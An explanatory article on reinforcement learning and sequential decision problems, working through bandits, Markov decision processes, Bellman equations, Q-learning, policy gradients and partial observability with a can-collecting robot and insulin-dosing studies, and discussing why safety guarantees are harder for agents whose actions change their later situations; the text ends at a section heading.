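# Sequential Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning, and Why Safety Is Harder to Guarantee Than in One-Shot Prediction

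## What is a sequential decision problem?

In a sequential decision problem, each choice changes the situation in which later choices are made. In chess, for example, a capture that wins a pawn now can expose the king ten moves later. Driving a car, running an oil refinery and setting a hospital patient's insulin dose day by day have the same structure. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such problems when nobody can tell the learner the right choice in advance. The learner, called the agent, chooses actions, and everything outside it that responds to them is called the environment. After each step the agent receives a number, called the reward, and its task is to maximize the long-run total. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, identify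 trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the subject's two most distinguishing features.

Sequential decision problems are easiest to understand if we start with a task that has none of their distinctive features, then add those features one at a time.

### From labelling an X-ray to dosing a patient

A program that labels chest X-rays does one-shot prediction. It receives an image, gives a label, and is finished with that patient. The label doesn't affect the next patient's condition, although some predictions do change what they predict, as a published forecast of a bank run may. Developers build X-ray programs by supervised learning, which means they collect images along with the correct labels and adjust the program until its outputs match. The correct label doesn't depend on the program's answer, so every example shows what the program should have answered, even when it was wrong.

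The usual theory of supervised learning assumes that cases are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Each case comes separately from the same unchanging source, like a ball drawn from an urn and put back before the next draw. Under this assumption, the error rate on cases held out of training is a fair estimate of the error rate in use. The assumption fails if the cases in use differ from those in training or testing. Researchers call this distribution shift.

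The effect of a shift on a model's performance varies widely, and nobody knows how large the loss will be until someone tests the model at the new site. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* (Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues, 2025) tested a network trained on inpatient images from a Boston hospital on 259,361 images from veterans attending outpatient clinics, 93% of them men. The measure was AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For most of the 14 labels the AUC hardly changed, but for an enlarged central region of the chest it fell from 0.727 to 0.519. The labels may account for part of that fall, since two programs for extracting them from the radiologists' reports found the condition in very different numbers of the veterans' studies (33,970 and 7,466). In *NeuroPlast*, a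 pneumonia classifier's accuracy fell from 97.9% on children in Guangzhou to 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still caught nearly every pneumonia but wrongly flagged about four in ten healthy patients. The newer models in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* lost only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points of AUC at other institutions.

In a bandit problem, the agent chooses repeatedly among several options and sees only the payoff of the one it chose, not which option was best. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Sutton and Barto give the example of a doctor choosing among experimental treatments for a series of seriously ill patients. If a patient recovers, the doctor learns something about that treatment but nothing about the others. The new difficulty is partial feedback, which forces the agent to compromise between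 exploiting the option that looks best so far and exploring the rest.

Sutton and Barto tested the effect of exploration on 2,000 randomly generated ten-option problems, with 1,000 choices in each. A method that always took the option with the best average so far levelled off at a reward of about 1 per choice, when about 1.55 was possible. It found the best option in only a third of the problems, because in the others it never returned to that option after a low early reward. A method that chose at random one time in ten usually found the best option. In medicine, that method would choose one in ten of the patients' treatments at random.

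A contextual bandit adds a situation that varies from one choice to the next and that the agent can see before choosing. One of Sutton and Barto's exercises shows how this information helps. There are two options, and the world is in case A or case B with equal probability. The options give average rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 in case A, and 0.9 and 0.8 in case B. An agent that cannot tell the cases apart averages 0.5 whatever it does, while one that can tell them apart averages 0.55 by choosing the second option in case A and the first in case B. The agent therefore has to learn a policy, which specifies an action for each situation, rather than a single best action.

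In a contextual bandit, a mistake still affects only one payoff. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the problem so that the next situation depends on neither the present situation nor the agent's action. Its main example is online advertising, where the situation is the web page a reader is looking at and the action is the choice of advert. Whether a real application fits the definition depends on how the world behaves, not on the software. If yesterday's adverts drove some readers away from the site, the situations do depend on past actions, and the application is not a contextual bandit.

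Insulin dosing does not fit it at all. Today's dose alters tomorrow's blood glucose, and tomorrow's glucose is what the next dose has to deal with. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing*, a review of drug dosing, accordingly treats a course of treatment as a chain of linked choices. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) gives the exact relation to the simpler problem. A Markov decision process, the standard formal model of sequential choice, is a series of contextual bandits in which the context no longer comes from outside but depends on earlier states and actions. (A state is the information about the present situation that is enough to predict what each action will lead to.)

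In a sequential decision problem, the consequences of a decision can arrive late, which makes it hard to tell which decision caused them. An evening insulin dose that looks right at bedtime may push glucose dangerously low at three in the morning, and a bad reading on the fourth day may result from the second day's dose, the third's, or both. Marvin Minsky gave the name "credit-assignment problem" in 1961 to the difficulty of dividing credit for a result among the many decisions that may have produced it.

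The other is that the agent's data now depend on its own policy. A cautious doser mostly sees patients with high glucose and learns little about low glucose, while an aggressive one does the reverse. A bandit's choices also determine which payoffs it sees, but they don't affect which situations it faces. A lecture slide titled *Contrast with Supervised Learning* notes that a small local change in the policy can make a huge difference to the total reward. Changing the dose in one state, for example, changes how often the patient reaches all the others. The i.i.d. assumption therefore fails both because successive readings from one patient are not independent and because their distribution changes whenever the policy does.

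In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the records of 12,981 inpatients to build a model of how a patient's glucose responds to treatment, then trained a dosing policy on that model. They did not train the policy only to copy doctors' doses, because that would assume the doctors' choices are the best possible. They did include some copying in the training to keep the doses within a reasonable range. In a trial with 16 patients, mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, but the trial had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the system.

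A randomised trial provides better evidence that software can handle multi-day dosing. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) assigned 149 inpatients either to senior physicians or to an AI system that recomputed the insulin dose every day for five days. Glucose stayed in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the physicians, which met the trial's standard for the system being no worse. But the trial tested the system only with physicians able to veto its doses. They reviewed every recommendation before a patient received the dose and accepted 752 of 760.

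| Problem | What the learner finds out | What its choice does to later situations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prediction | The correct answer, whatever it said | Nothing | Labelling an X-ray |
| Bandit | The payoff of the chosen option only | Nothing; there is only one situation | Choosing a treatment for each of a series of similar patients |
| Contextual bandit | The payoff of the chosen option only | Nothing; situations vary on their own | Choosing an advert for a web page |
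| Sequential problem | Rewards that may arrive many steps late | Changes them, and with them the data | Setting insulin doses over several days |

### A world that changes and a world that the agent changes

Change over time does not by itself make a problem sequential. Sutton and Barto discuss bandits whose payoffs drift, so that last month's best option may not be this month's, although nothing the agent did caused the drift. A simple remedy is to give recent rewards more weight. After each new reward R, the agent moves its estimate Q of an option's value a fixed fraction α of the way towards it:

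Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

Each new reward multiplies the weight of every earlier one by 1 − α. With α = 0.1, a reward from twenty trials ago counts about an eighth as much as the latest. Because old rewards steadily lose weight, the agent keeps up with slow changes in its environment.

The two sorts of change differ in whether the later situations depend on what the agent did. Influenza season alters the mix of X-rays arriving at a hospital however the agent labels them, whereas glucose falls after an injection because the agent gave it. A hospital can therefore test a new labelling program on last winter's X-rays, because the same patients would have come in whichever program was in use. But last winter's glucose readings resulted from last winter's doses, so they don't directly show what would have happened under another dosing policy.

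*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) also distinguishes contextual problems from Markov decision processes by whether actions influence the next state, and adds that this influence requires planning as well as learning. Planning can be hard even when nothing is uncertain. For example, a chess player knows exactly how every move changes the board but still has trouble finding a good one.

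### The name and the history

Some writers use "reinforcement learning" to include one-shot bandit problems. They consider it essential that the learner must improve a score without being able to calculate how a small change in its output would alter that score, which can be true of a single choice or a long series. Sutton and Barto treat bandits as a special case with only one state, and reserve "full reinforcement learning problem" for cases where actions affect what comes next. The ambiguity remains in work on language models, where Murphy lists separate families of algorithms for single-turn and multi-turn training. A statement about the safety of "reinforcement learning" may therefore concern a system that answers once or one that acts for hours.

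In the mid-1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, which finds the best current choice by working backwards from the value of the situations it can lead to. He introduced the Markov decision process in 1957, and in 1960 Ronald Howard added policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. These methods normally require a complete description of the system, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, a problem Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. Methods for learning from experience developed separately. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, published in 1959, improved through play and was the first to use what is now called temporal-difference learning, which corrects estimates using the difference between two successive estimates of the same quantity.

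For the next two decades most researchers moved to supervised learning, which some of them mistook for the same thing. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton revived the older idea at the University of Massachusetts around 1980. In 1989 Chris Watkins combined it with dynamic programming in Q-learning, a method that learns the long-run value of each action in each state from experience alone. Sutton and Barto published their textbook in 1998 and a second edition in 2018. In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery named them winners of the 2024 Turing Award. ACM (2025) traces AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, and part of the training of ChatGPT to their work. It also explains that they dropped the older theory's assumption that the agent knows everything about the decision process, so in reinforcement learning the environment and the rewards may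 both be unknown. This made the methods widely usable, but it also means that an agent may have to act in surroundings that nobody has fully described.

### What a safety guarantee consists of

A safety guarantee is a proof that specified bad events will not happen, or will happen with at most a stated probability, over a stated period and under stated assumptions. A guarantee that leaves any of these unspecified assures little.

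In the insulin example, the bad event might be a glucose reading below 54 mg/dL, the level that Ying and colleagues count as clinically significant. The probability might be one in a thousand, but it matters whether that is per dose or per year. If every daily dose carried an independent risk of one in a thousand, the risk over a year would be about 31%. The assumptions might be that the glucose meter works, that the patient eats roughly what the hospital serves, and that the patient's response to insulin stays within some known range.

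*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components for guaranteeing safety. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, a world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check. The proof holds relative to the world model, so an error in the model can make a formally correct proof useless in practice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise includes both systems that are certain to meet their specification and systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. It also notes that a guarantee may cover only some modules of a larger system.

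A good test record is weaker than this. No patient in either arm of the insulin trial had a reading below 40 mg/dL, which is reassuring, but the trial covered only 149 people over five days, with doctors checking the doses. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That inference is generous, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have about a 37% chance of a clean run. It also requires road conditions to stay as they were during the test. Human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and the old figure would then no longer apply.

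Dalrymple and colleagues are arguing for their own programme, and they accept that harder tests, such as deliberate attempts to make a system fail, give stronger bounds. Their point about time is still hard to dispute. They advise developers to assume that distribution shift will occur, because inputs drift over long periods and powerful systems are likely to create unfamiliar situations by being used. An X-ray classifier faces such a shift when the hospital buys a new scanner or serves a different population, whereas a dosing agent can cause one by changing its own policy, even with the same patients in the same ward.

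## How does reinforcement learning state and solve the problem?

To prove anything about an agent whose actions change its later situations, researchers need an exact description of the agent, its surroundings and its goal. Reinforcement learning uses the Markov decision process (MDP) for this. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, explains the theory and includes an example small enough to solve by hand, in which a robot collects empty cans.

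### The loop between agent and environment

Time in an MDP runs in steps. At step t the agent receives the state Sₜ and chooses an action Aₜ. The environment responds with a reward Rₜ₊₁ and a new state Sₜ₊₁, and the cycle repeats. One run produces a trajectory:

S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

The steps need not take equal amounts of time. An action can be a voltage applied to a robot's motor or a decision to go to graduate school.

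A single function, called the dynamics, describes the environment:

p(s′, r | s, a)

This is the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, given that the agent takes action a in state s. For each state and action, these probabilities add up to 1. They determine everything else about the environment, such as the average reward for an action.

The dynamics depend only on the present state and action, which is called the Markov property. Sutton and Barto treat it as a requirement on the state, not on the world, because the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. A glucose reading alone is not enough, since yesterday's long-acting insulin may still be working. Adding recent doses brings the state closer to meeting the requirement. The current position on a Go board is not enough either, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The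 program AlphaGo Zero therefore took as input the current board, the seven before it and the colour to play.

The boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of choice. Usually, anything the agent cannot change at will counts as part of the environment, including a robot's motors, sensors and battery. The reward calculation is also part of the environment, so the framework assumes that the agent cannot simply rewrite its own reward. The agent may still know how parts of the environment work.

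The reward is always a single number. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is that any goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected total of these numbers. The designer still has to find numbers that express the right goal.

### A robot that collects cans

The robot works in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. Its state is the battery level, which is either high or low. On each step it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go back to its base to recharge. Recharging a high battery would be pointless, so the robot can choose to recharge only when the battery is low.

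Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it, and the robot receives a reward of −3. Sutton and Barto don't specify the other numbers. Suppose a search yields 2 cans and a wait yields 1. Suppose also that a search that starts on a high battery leaves it high with probability 0.8, and one that starts on a low battery avoids running flat with probability 0.6. The complete dynamics fit in a small table.

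| Battery | Action | Next battery level | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | High | 0.8 | 2 |
| High | Search | Low | 0.2 | 2 |
| High | Wait | High | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Search | Low | 0.6 | 2 |
| Low | Search | High, after a rescue | 0.4 | −3 |
| Low | Wait | Low | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Recharge | High | 1 | 0 |

When the battery is low, searching has an average immediate reward of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, the same as recharging and less than waiting. Waiting is therefore the best action if only the immediate reward counts.

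### Adding up the rewards

The agent's aim is to maximize its expected return, which is some total of the rewards from the present step onwards. In an episodic task, such as a game of chess, the run ends at a final step T and the return can be a plain sum:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + Rₜ₊₂ + … + R_T

A plain sum of rewards can leave out something the designer cares about. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times. An escape after ten steps and an escape after ten thousand have the same return, so maximizing the return doesn't favor a faster escape. A reward of −1 for every step before the escape would give faster escapes a higher return.

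A continuing task, such as running a refinery, has no final step, and the plain sum can grow without limit. The standard remedy is to discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, this sum is finite. A reward of 1 on every step forever, for instance, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The sum also has a property on which most of the later theory depends. The return from one step equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the step after it:

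Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

Discounting can greatly reduce the weight an agent gives to harm that arrives late. Even with γ = 0.99, which reduces an event's weight by only 1% per step, an event 500 steps away counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7% of its size. An agent maximizing this return would accept a loss of 1,000 500 steps from now for a gain of 7 today. With γ = 0.999, the same loss would count for 61% of its size, and the agent would refuse the trade.

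Because γ applies per step, how far ahead the agent looks in real time depends on how often it acts. Five hundred steps are about sixteen months for an agent that sets one insulin dose a day, but only 50 seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second. A designer who speeds up a controller without changing γ therefore also shortens the time over which it weighs future rewards.

The effect appears in one of Sutton and Barto's standard tasks, in which the agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a hinged pole upright. In one version, the reward is −1 whenever the pole falls and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, a first fall on the tenth step lowers the return by 0.91, while a first fall on the five-hundredth lowers it by less than 0.007. The return is still higher if the pole never falls than if it falls after 500 steps, but the difference is so small that noise in learning could easily hide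 it.

### Values and the Bellman equation

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. The state value v_π(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows the policy. The action value q_π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards.

Computing a value directly would mean averaging over every possible future. The recursive form of the return avoids this, because it ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can come next:

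v_π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv_π(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation for the policy π. The sums average over the actions the policy may choose and then over the ways the environment may respond. Each possibility contributes its reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Each state has one such equation, and together the equations have exactly one solution.

Take the policy that always chooses the action with the highest average immediate reward. It searches when the battery is high and waits when it is low. With γ = 0.9, its two Bellman equations are:

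v(low) = 1 + 0.9 v(low)

v(high) = 2 + 0.9 [0.8 v(high) + 0.2 v(low)]

The first equation gives v(low) = 1/0.1 = 10. Substituting this into the second gives v(high) = 3.8 + 0.72 v(high), so v(high) = 3.8/0.28 = 13.57. Once the battery is low, this robot stands still forever and collects one can per step from passers-by. It never recharges, because recharging earns no immediate reward.

### Finding the best policy

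In a finite MDP, at least one policy does as well as or better than every other policy from every state. Its values, written v\*, satisfy a version of the Bellman equation that takes the best action in place of an average over the policy's actions:

v\*(s) = maxₐ Σ_{s′,r} p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv\*(s′)]

For the robot this gives two equations, with one entry for each action:

v\*(high) = max of
- search: 2 + 0.72 v\*(high) + 0.18 v\*(low)
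- wait: 1 + 0.9 v\*(high)

v\*(low) = max of
- search: 0 + 0.36 v\*(high) + 0.54 v\*(low)
- wait: 1 + 0.9 v\*(low)
- recharge: 0.9 v\*(high)

The maximum makes these equations nonlinear, but with so few actions one can guess the answer and check it. Suppose that the best policy searches when the battery is high and recharges when it is low. Then v(low) = 0.9 v(high), and substituting this into the search line gives

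v(high) = 2 + 0.72 v(high) + 0.162 v(high) = 2 + 0.882 v(high)

so v(high) = 2/0.118 = 16.95 and v(low) = 15.25. To check the guess, put these values into the other lines. Waiting on a high battery comes to 16.25, which is less than 16.95. On a low battery, searching comes to 14.34 and waiting to 14.73, both less than 15.25. No single change of action improves the policy, so it satisfies the optimality equation and is the best there is.

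The robot has only six policies that make a definite choice in each state, and the same algebra gives the values of all of them.

| High battery | Low battery | Value from high | Value from low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Recharge | 16.95 | 15.25 |
| Search | Search | 14.38 | 11.25 |
| Search | Wait | 13.57 | 10.00 |
| Wait | Wait | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Wait | Recharge | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| Wait | Search | 10.00 | 7.83 |

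The policy that maximizes only the next reward has a value 20% lower than the best policy's when the battery starts high, and a third lower when it starts low.

The best policy depends on the discount factor, γ. Recharging takes a step now and leads to more reward later, so it is worthwhile only if later rewards count for enough. Solving the equations for a general γ shows that recharging beats waiting when γ is above 5/9, or about 0.56. Below that, standing still on a low battery is optimal by the measure the robot's designer chose.

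The best policy also depends on the penalty for a rescue. When the penalty is 3, the best policy never runs the battery flat, because searching on a low battery lowers the expected return. No rule forbids it. If the penalty were less than about 0.71, the best policy would be to search even on a low battery, and the robot would regularly need rescuing. An agent that maximizes expected return avoids a bad event only if doing so increases that return.

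Sutton and Barto prove that in an endless task, the average of a policy's discounted values over the states it visits in the long run equals its average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. The best robot policy, for example, spends five-sixths of its steps on a high battery, so it collects 1.67 cans per step, and its two values average 16.67 when weighted by the share of steps spent in each state. Ranking policies by this average therefore gives the same order whatever γ is. For this reason, Sutton and Barto prefer to maximize average reward directly in large continuing tasks. Average reward gives full weight to harm that keeps recurring, however late it starts, but no weight to a single accident that leaves all later rewards unchanged.

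### Value iteration, when the dynamics are available

Guessing and checking is impractical for larger problems. Value iteration, one of Bellman's dynamic programming methods, instead starts with any value estimates, puts them into the right-hand side of the optimality equation, takes the results as new estimates, and repeats.

Starting from zero, the first sweep through the robot's two states gives 2 for a high battery and 1 for a low one, which are the best immediate rewards. The second gives 3.62 and 1.90, and waiting is still the better action on a low battery. In the third sweep, recharging is worth 0.9 × 3.62 = 3.26 and waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.90 = 2.71, so recharging becomes the preferred action and remains so. Each later sweep reduces the remaining error by about a tenth. The policy is correct after three sweeps, but the estimates take about 70 to come within 0.01 of the true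 values.

If the agent knows the true state values, it can compare actions by looking only one step ahead, because the value of the next state already accounts for everything that may follow. If it knows the true action values, it can take the action with the highest value without looking ahead at all.

A problem with n states and k actions has kⁿ policies that choose one fixed action in each state, but dynamic programming methods such as value iteration can find the best one with work that grows only polynomially in n and k. Sutton and Barto wrote in 2018 that such methods could handle MDPs with millions of states. Backgammon, however, has about 10²⁰ states, and at a million states per second, one sweep through them would take around three million years.

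An exact solution requires accurate knowledge of the dynamics, enough computing power, and states that have the Markov property. Sutton and Barto say these three assumptions are rarely all true in practice. In backgammon, only the computing power is insufficient. For a patient taking insulin, the dynamics aren't known accurately, and the states probably lack the Markov property too.

### Learning values from experience

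An agent without the dynamics can still estimate values from what happens to it. The simplest way is to wait until the end of an episode, see what the return was, and average such returns for each state. This is the Monte Carlo method. Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait for the end. After each step it moves the estimate V(S) for the state just left towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the state just reached:

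V(S) ← V(S) + α[R + γV(S′) − V(S)]

The step size α works as it did in the bandit update, and the quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the two methods with a drive home from work. On leaving the highway, a driver expects to need another 15 minutes. Ten minutes later the driver is stuck behind a truck and expects to need 10 more, but the rest of the drive takes 13. A Monte Carlo learner waits until the driver is home to update its estimate for the highway exit. The drive from the exit took 23 minutes, so with α = 0.5 it raises the estimate from 15 to 19. A temporal-difference learner updates the estimate as soon as the driver is behind the truck. The 10 minutes elapsed plus the 10 expected make 20, so with the same α it raises the estimate from 15 to 17.5.

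For any fixed policy, temporal-difference learning provably converges to the right values even though it learns one guess from another, provided that the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state and reduces the step size suitably. It can also make better use of limited data. Suppose that in eight episodes an agent has visited state B eight times, with a final reward of 1 on six of those visits and 0 on the other two. It has visited state A once, in an episode that went on to B and ended with a reward of 0. The Monte Carlo estimate for A is 0, the only return seen from that state. Applied repeatedly to the same data, temporal-difference learning arrives at 0.75, because A led to B, which has an estimated value of 0.75. That is the better forecast if the process is Markov. The estimate may be much too optimistic if arriving from A makes a bad outcome at B more likely, which a properly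 defined state would have recorded.

State values alone don't tell an agent without a model what to do, since it cannot work out where each action leads. Watkins's Q-learning therefore estimates the value of each action in each state:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

Suppose the can-collecting robot currently estimates the value of searching with a high battery at 12, and its highest estimate for a low battery is 9, for recharging. It searches, finds 2 cans, and its battery drops to low. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this step gives a new estimate of 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1, which is 1.9 below the old one. The robot moves its old estimate a tenth of the way toward the new one, from 12 to 11.81.

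Now suppose the robot searches again on the low battery and runs flat. If its estimate for that action was 6, the new evidence is −3 + 0.9 × 11.81 = 7.63, and the estimate rises to 6.16. This increase is correct even though the action stranded the robot, because the rescue leaves it with a full battery, which is worth far more than the 3 points it lost.

Q-learning converges to the optimal action values if the agent keeps a table with an entry for every action in every state, reduces the step size suitably, and keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. A robot that always recharged when its battery was low would never learn the value of searching in that state, so agents usually take a random action now and then, as in bandit problems. The convergence theorem doesn't limit how bad the results of those random actions can be while the agent is learning.

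The maximum in the update also affects the policy the agent learns. The update values the next state as if the agent will always take the best action from then on, even while the agent is still taking some actions at random. In Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking task, the shortest path to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff, and the reward is −100 for a fall and −1 for every other step. With one action in ten chosen at random, Q-learning learned the path along the edge, and the agent occasionally fell off. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, whether or not it is random. It learned a longer path away from the edge and earned more reward during learning. If the share of random actions had gradually fallen to zero, both methods would have ended up on the short path.

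Taking the maximum also biases value estimates upwards, because the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high by chance. Sutton and Barto tested this with a choice between ending an episode for a reward of 0 and moving to a state where each of many actions gives a random reward averaging −0.1. Moving is the worse choice on average, but Q-learning strongly favoured it early in training. Double Q-learning, which uses one set of estimates to pick the best action and another to value it, largely avoided the error.

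### When a table is too large

Most interesting problems have far too many states to list in a table, so the agent uses a neural network or some other formula whose adjustable weights are shared among all the states. Adjusting the weights to correct one estimate then changes others, and some of the guarantees no longer hold.

Sutton and Barto show how this can diverge with only two states and one weight. The agent estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w, and moving from the first to the second brings no reward. Suppose w starts at 10 and γ is nearly 1. When the agent moves from the first state, valued at 10, to the second, valued at 20, it raises w to bring the first estimate up, but this raises the second estimate too. Repeating this update with α = 0.1 takes w to about 11, then 12.1, and so on without limit. This growth happens whenever γ is above 0.5, and a smaller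 step size only slows it.

The runaway growth in w happens only if the agent keeps learning from this one transition without learning from what follows it. That can happen when the agent learns about one policy from data gathered under another, as in Q-learning. If the agent followed the policy it was learning about, it would continue from the second state, fail to receive the predicted reward, and lower w again. Many systems successfully combine Q-learning with neural networks, but the proof that Q-learning converges when its values are stored in a table doesn't cover them.

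Approximation also makes the quality of a policy uneven. An agent that learns from its own experience trains mostly on the states it encounters often. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s, played with exceptional skill, but Sutton and Barto note that it may have made bad decisions in a large fraction of all possible positions, because many of them never arise in games against experts. Those decisions would hardly affect its average score unless something moved play into such positions.

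### Learning the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself, which is a function with weights θ, often a neural network, that gives each action a probability. They change θ in a direction that increases the expected return J(θ).

The difficulty is that a change in θ also alters how often the agent reaches each state, and that effect depends on the unknown environment. The policy gradient theorem gets round this. For episodic tasks it gives the direction of improvement as

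∇J(θ) ∝ Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ q_π(s, a) ∇π(a | s, θ)

where μ(s) is the fraction of time the policy spends in state s and ∇ means the rate of change with respect to the weights. The formula contains μ itself but not the rate at which μ changes. An agent that simply follows its current policy visits the states in the proportions μ(s), so its own experience supplies the weighting that the formula needs.

The simplest method of this kind is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in its best-known form in 1992. It waits until the end of an episode and then, for each action taken, makes the update

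θ ← θ + αGₜ ∇ ln π(Aₜ | Sₜ, θ)

Suppose an agent has two actions and gives each an equal numerical preference, so each has a probability of 0.5. It takes the first action and the return is 5. With α = 0.1 and the usual formula for turning preferences into probabilities, the preference for the first action rises by 0.1 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the other falls by the same amount. The probability of the first action rises from 0.5 to 0.62. If the return had been −5, it would have fallen to 0.38.

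If every return is positive, REINFORCE makes every action it takes more likely, and it favors better actions only by increasing their probability more. Practical versions therefore subtract a baseline from the return, such as the estimated value of the state, so that an action becomes more likely only if its return was higher than expected. Subtracting the state's value doesn't change the average direction of the updates but makes them much less noisy. Murphy lists two later policy-based methods, PPO and GRPO, among the algorithms for training language models.

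The methods differ in what they need before they can work.

| Method | Needs the dynamics? | Needs exploration? | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | Yes | No | The optimal values, for a finite discounted MDP |
| Temporal-difference learning | No | No, it evaluates a policy as the agent follows it | The values of that policy |
| Q-learning | No | Yes, every action in every state, repeatedly | The optimal action values, if kept in a table |
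| Policy gradients | No | Yes, the policy itself must stay partly random | A policy that small changes do not improve |

Value iteration can thus find a policy before the agent has acted, but only if an accurate model already exists. Methods that improve a policy without a model require the agent to try actions whose results it can't yet predict. The agent can try them in a simulator, such as the model of patients' glucose that Wang and colleagues used, but then the policy depends on the simulator's accuracy.

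### When the agent cannot see the state

In a fully observed MDP, there is always a best policy that takes the same action every time it visits a given state. When different states look the same to the agent, the best policy may need to choose at random. Sutton and Barto describe a short corridor with three positions that the agent cannot tell apart. Each step gives a reward of −1, and in the middle position the two actions are reversed, so "right" moves the agent left. A policy that chooses "right" 95% of the time has an expected return below −44, and one that chooses "left" 95% of the time has an expected return below −82. The best policy chooses "right" with a probability of about 59% and has an expected return of −11.6.

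Most real agents can't observe the full state of their environment. A camera doesn't show what is behind a wall, and a glucose meter doesn't show how much insulin is still active. In Murphy's more general description, the environment sends the agent an observation, the agent uses it to update an internal state, and the agent's policy maps that state to an action. The MDP is the special case in which the observation reveals the environment's whole state. The general case, in which the environment's Markov state is hidden, is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP.

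The classical way to handle a POMDP is to replace the hidden state with a belief state, which is a list of the probabilities of all the possible hidden states given everything the agent has seen and done. Suppose that the robot has an unreliable battery gauge, which gives the right level 90% of the time. After one search from a high battery, the robot's belief is 80% high and 20% low. If the gauge then shows "low", Bayes' rule gives the probability that the battery really is low as

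(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

If the gauge shows "high", the probability of a low battery falls below 3%. The updated belief summarizes the whole history of readings and actions, and it stays the same length no matter how long the robot runs.

Belief states have the Markov property, so they turn the problem back into an ordinary MDP, and the Bellman equations apply as before. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) gives the construction. The reward for an action in a belief state is the average of its rewards in the possible hidden states, weighted by the probabilities of those states. After a "low" reading, searching has an average immediate reward of 0.31 × 2 + 0.69 × 0 = 0.62, compared with 1 for waiting.

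The construction has two drawbacks. The robot had two states and now has a belief state for every probability between 0 and 1, so a table can no longer hold all the values. Updating the belief by Bayes' rule also requires complete knowledge of how the hidden state changes and produces observations, which is more than value iteration required. Sutton and Barto note that the approach has many significant applications, but they don't recommend it as a route to artificial intelligence, because its assumptions and computation scale poorly.

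Large systems usually use an approximate state. The agent may keep its last few observations and actions, or use a neural network that learns what to remember. Such a summary may predict the next observation well and still lack the Markov property. Sutton and Barto warn that even slight errors in one-step predictions can make long-term predictions dramatically worse.

For example, suppose a pump with a worn seal has a 1% chance of failing on each step, but the agent's summary of the past leaves out the signs of wear, so the agent predicts a 0.1% chance. Its forecast for the next step is off by less than one percentage point, and a test of one-step accuracy would hardly show the error. Over 500 steps, however, the agent predicts a 61% chance that the pump survives, when the true chance is 0.7%. Any value the agent computes from its forecasts will include the same mistake.

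In 2018 Sutton and Barto wrote that no useful theoretical guarantees existed for approximate states of this kind. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that an agent can plan with a suitable approximate state with a bounded loss of performance, even in the worst case. The proof covers dynamic programming on the approximate state, and the paper's reinforcement learning experiment is a toy problem with simple dynamics and a cost only at the end. The paper leaves open how to train neural networks that produce good approximate states in large, realistic problems.

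## What does a safety guarantee for a one-shot predictor rest on?

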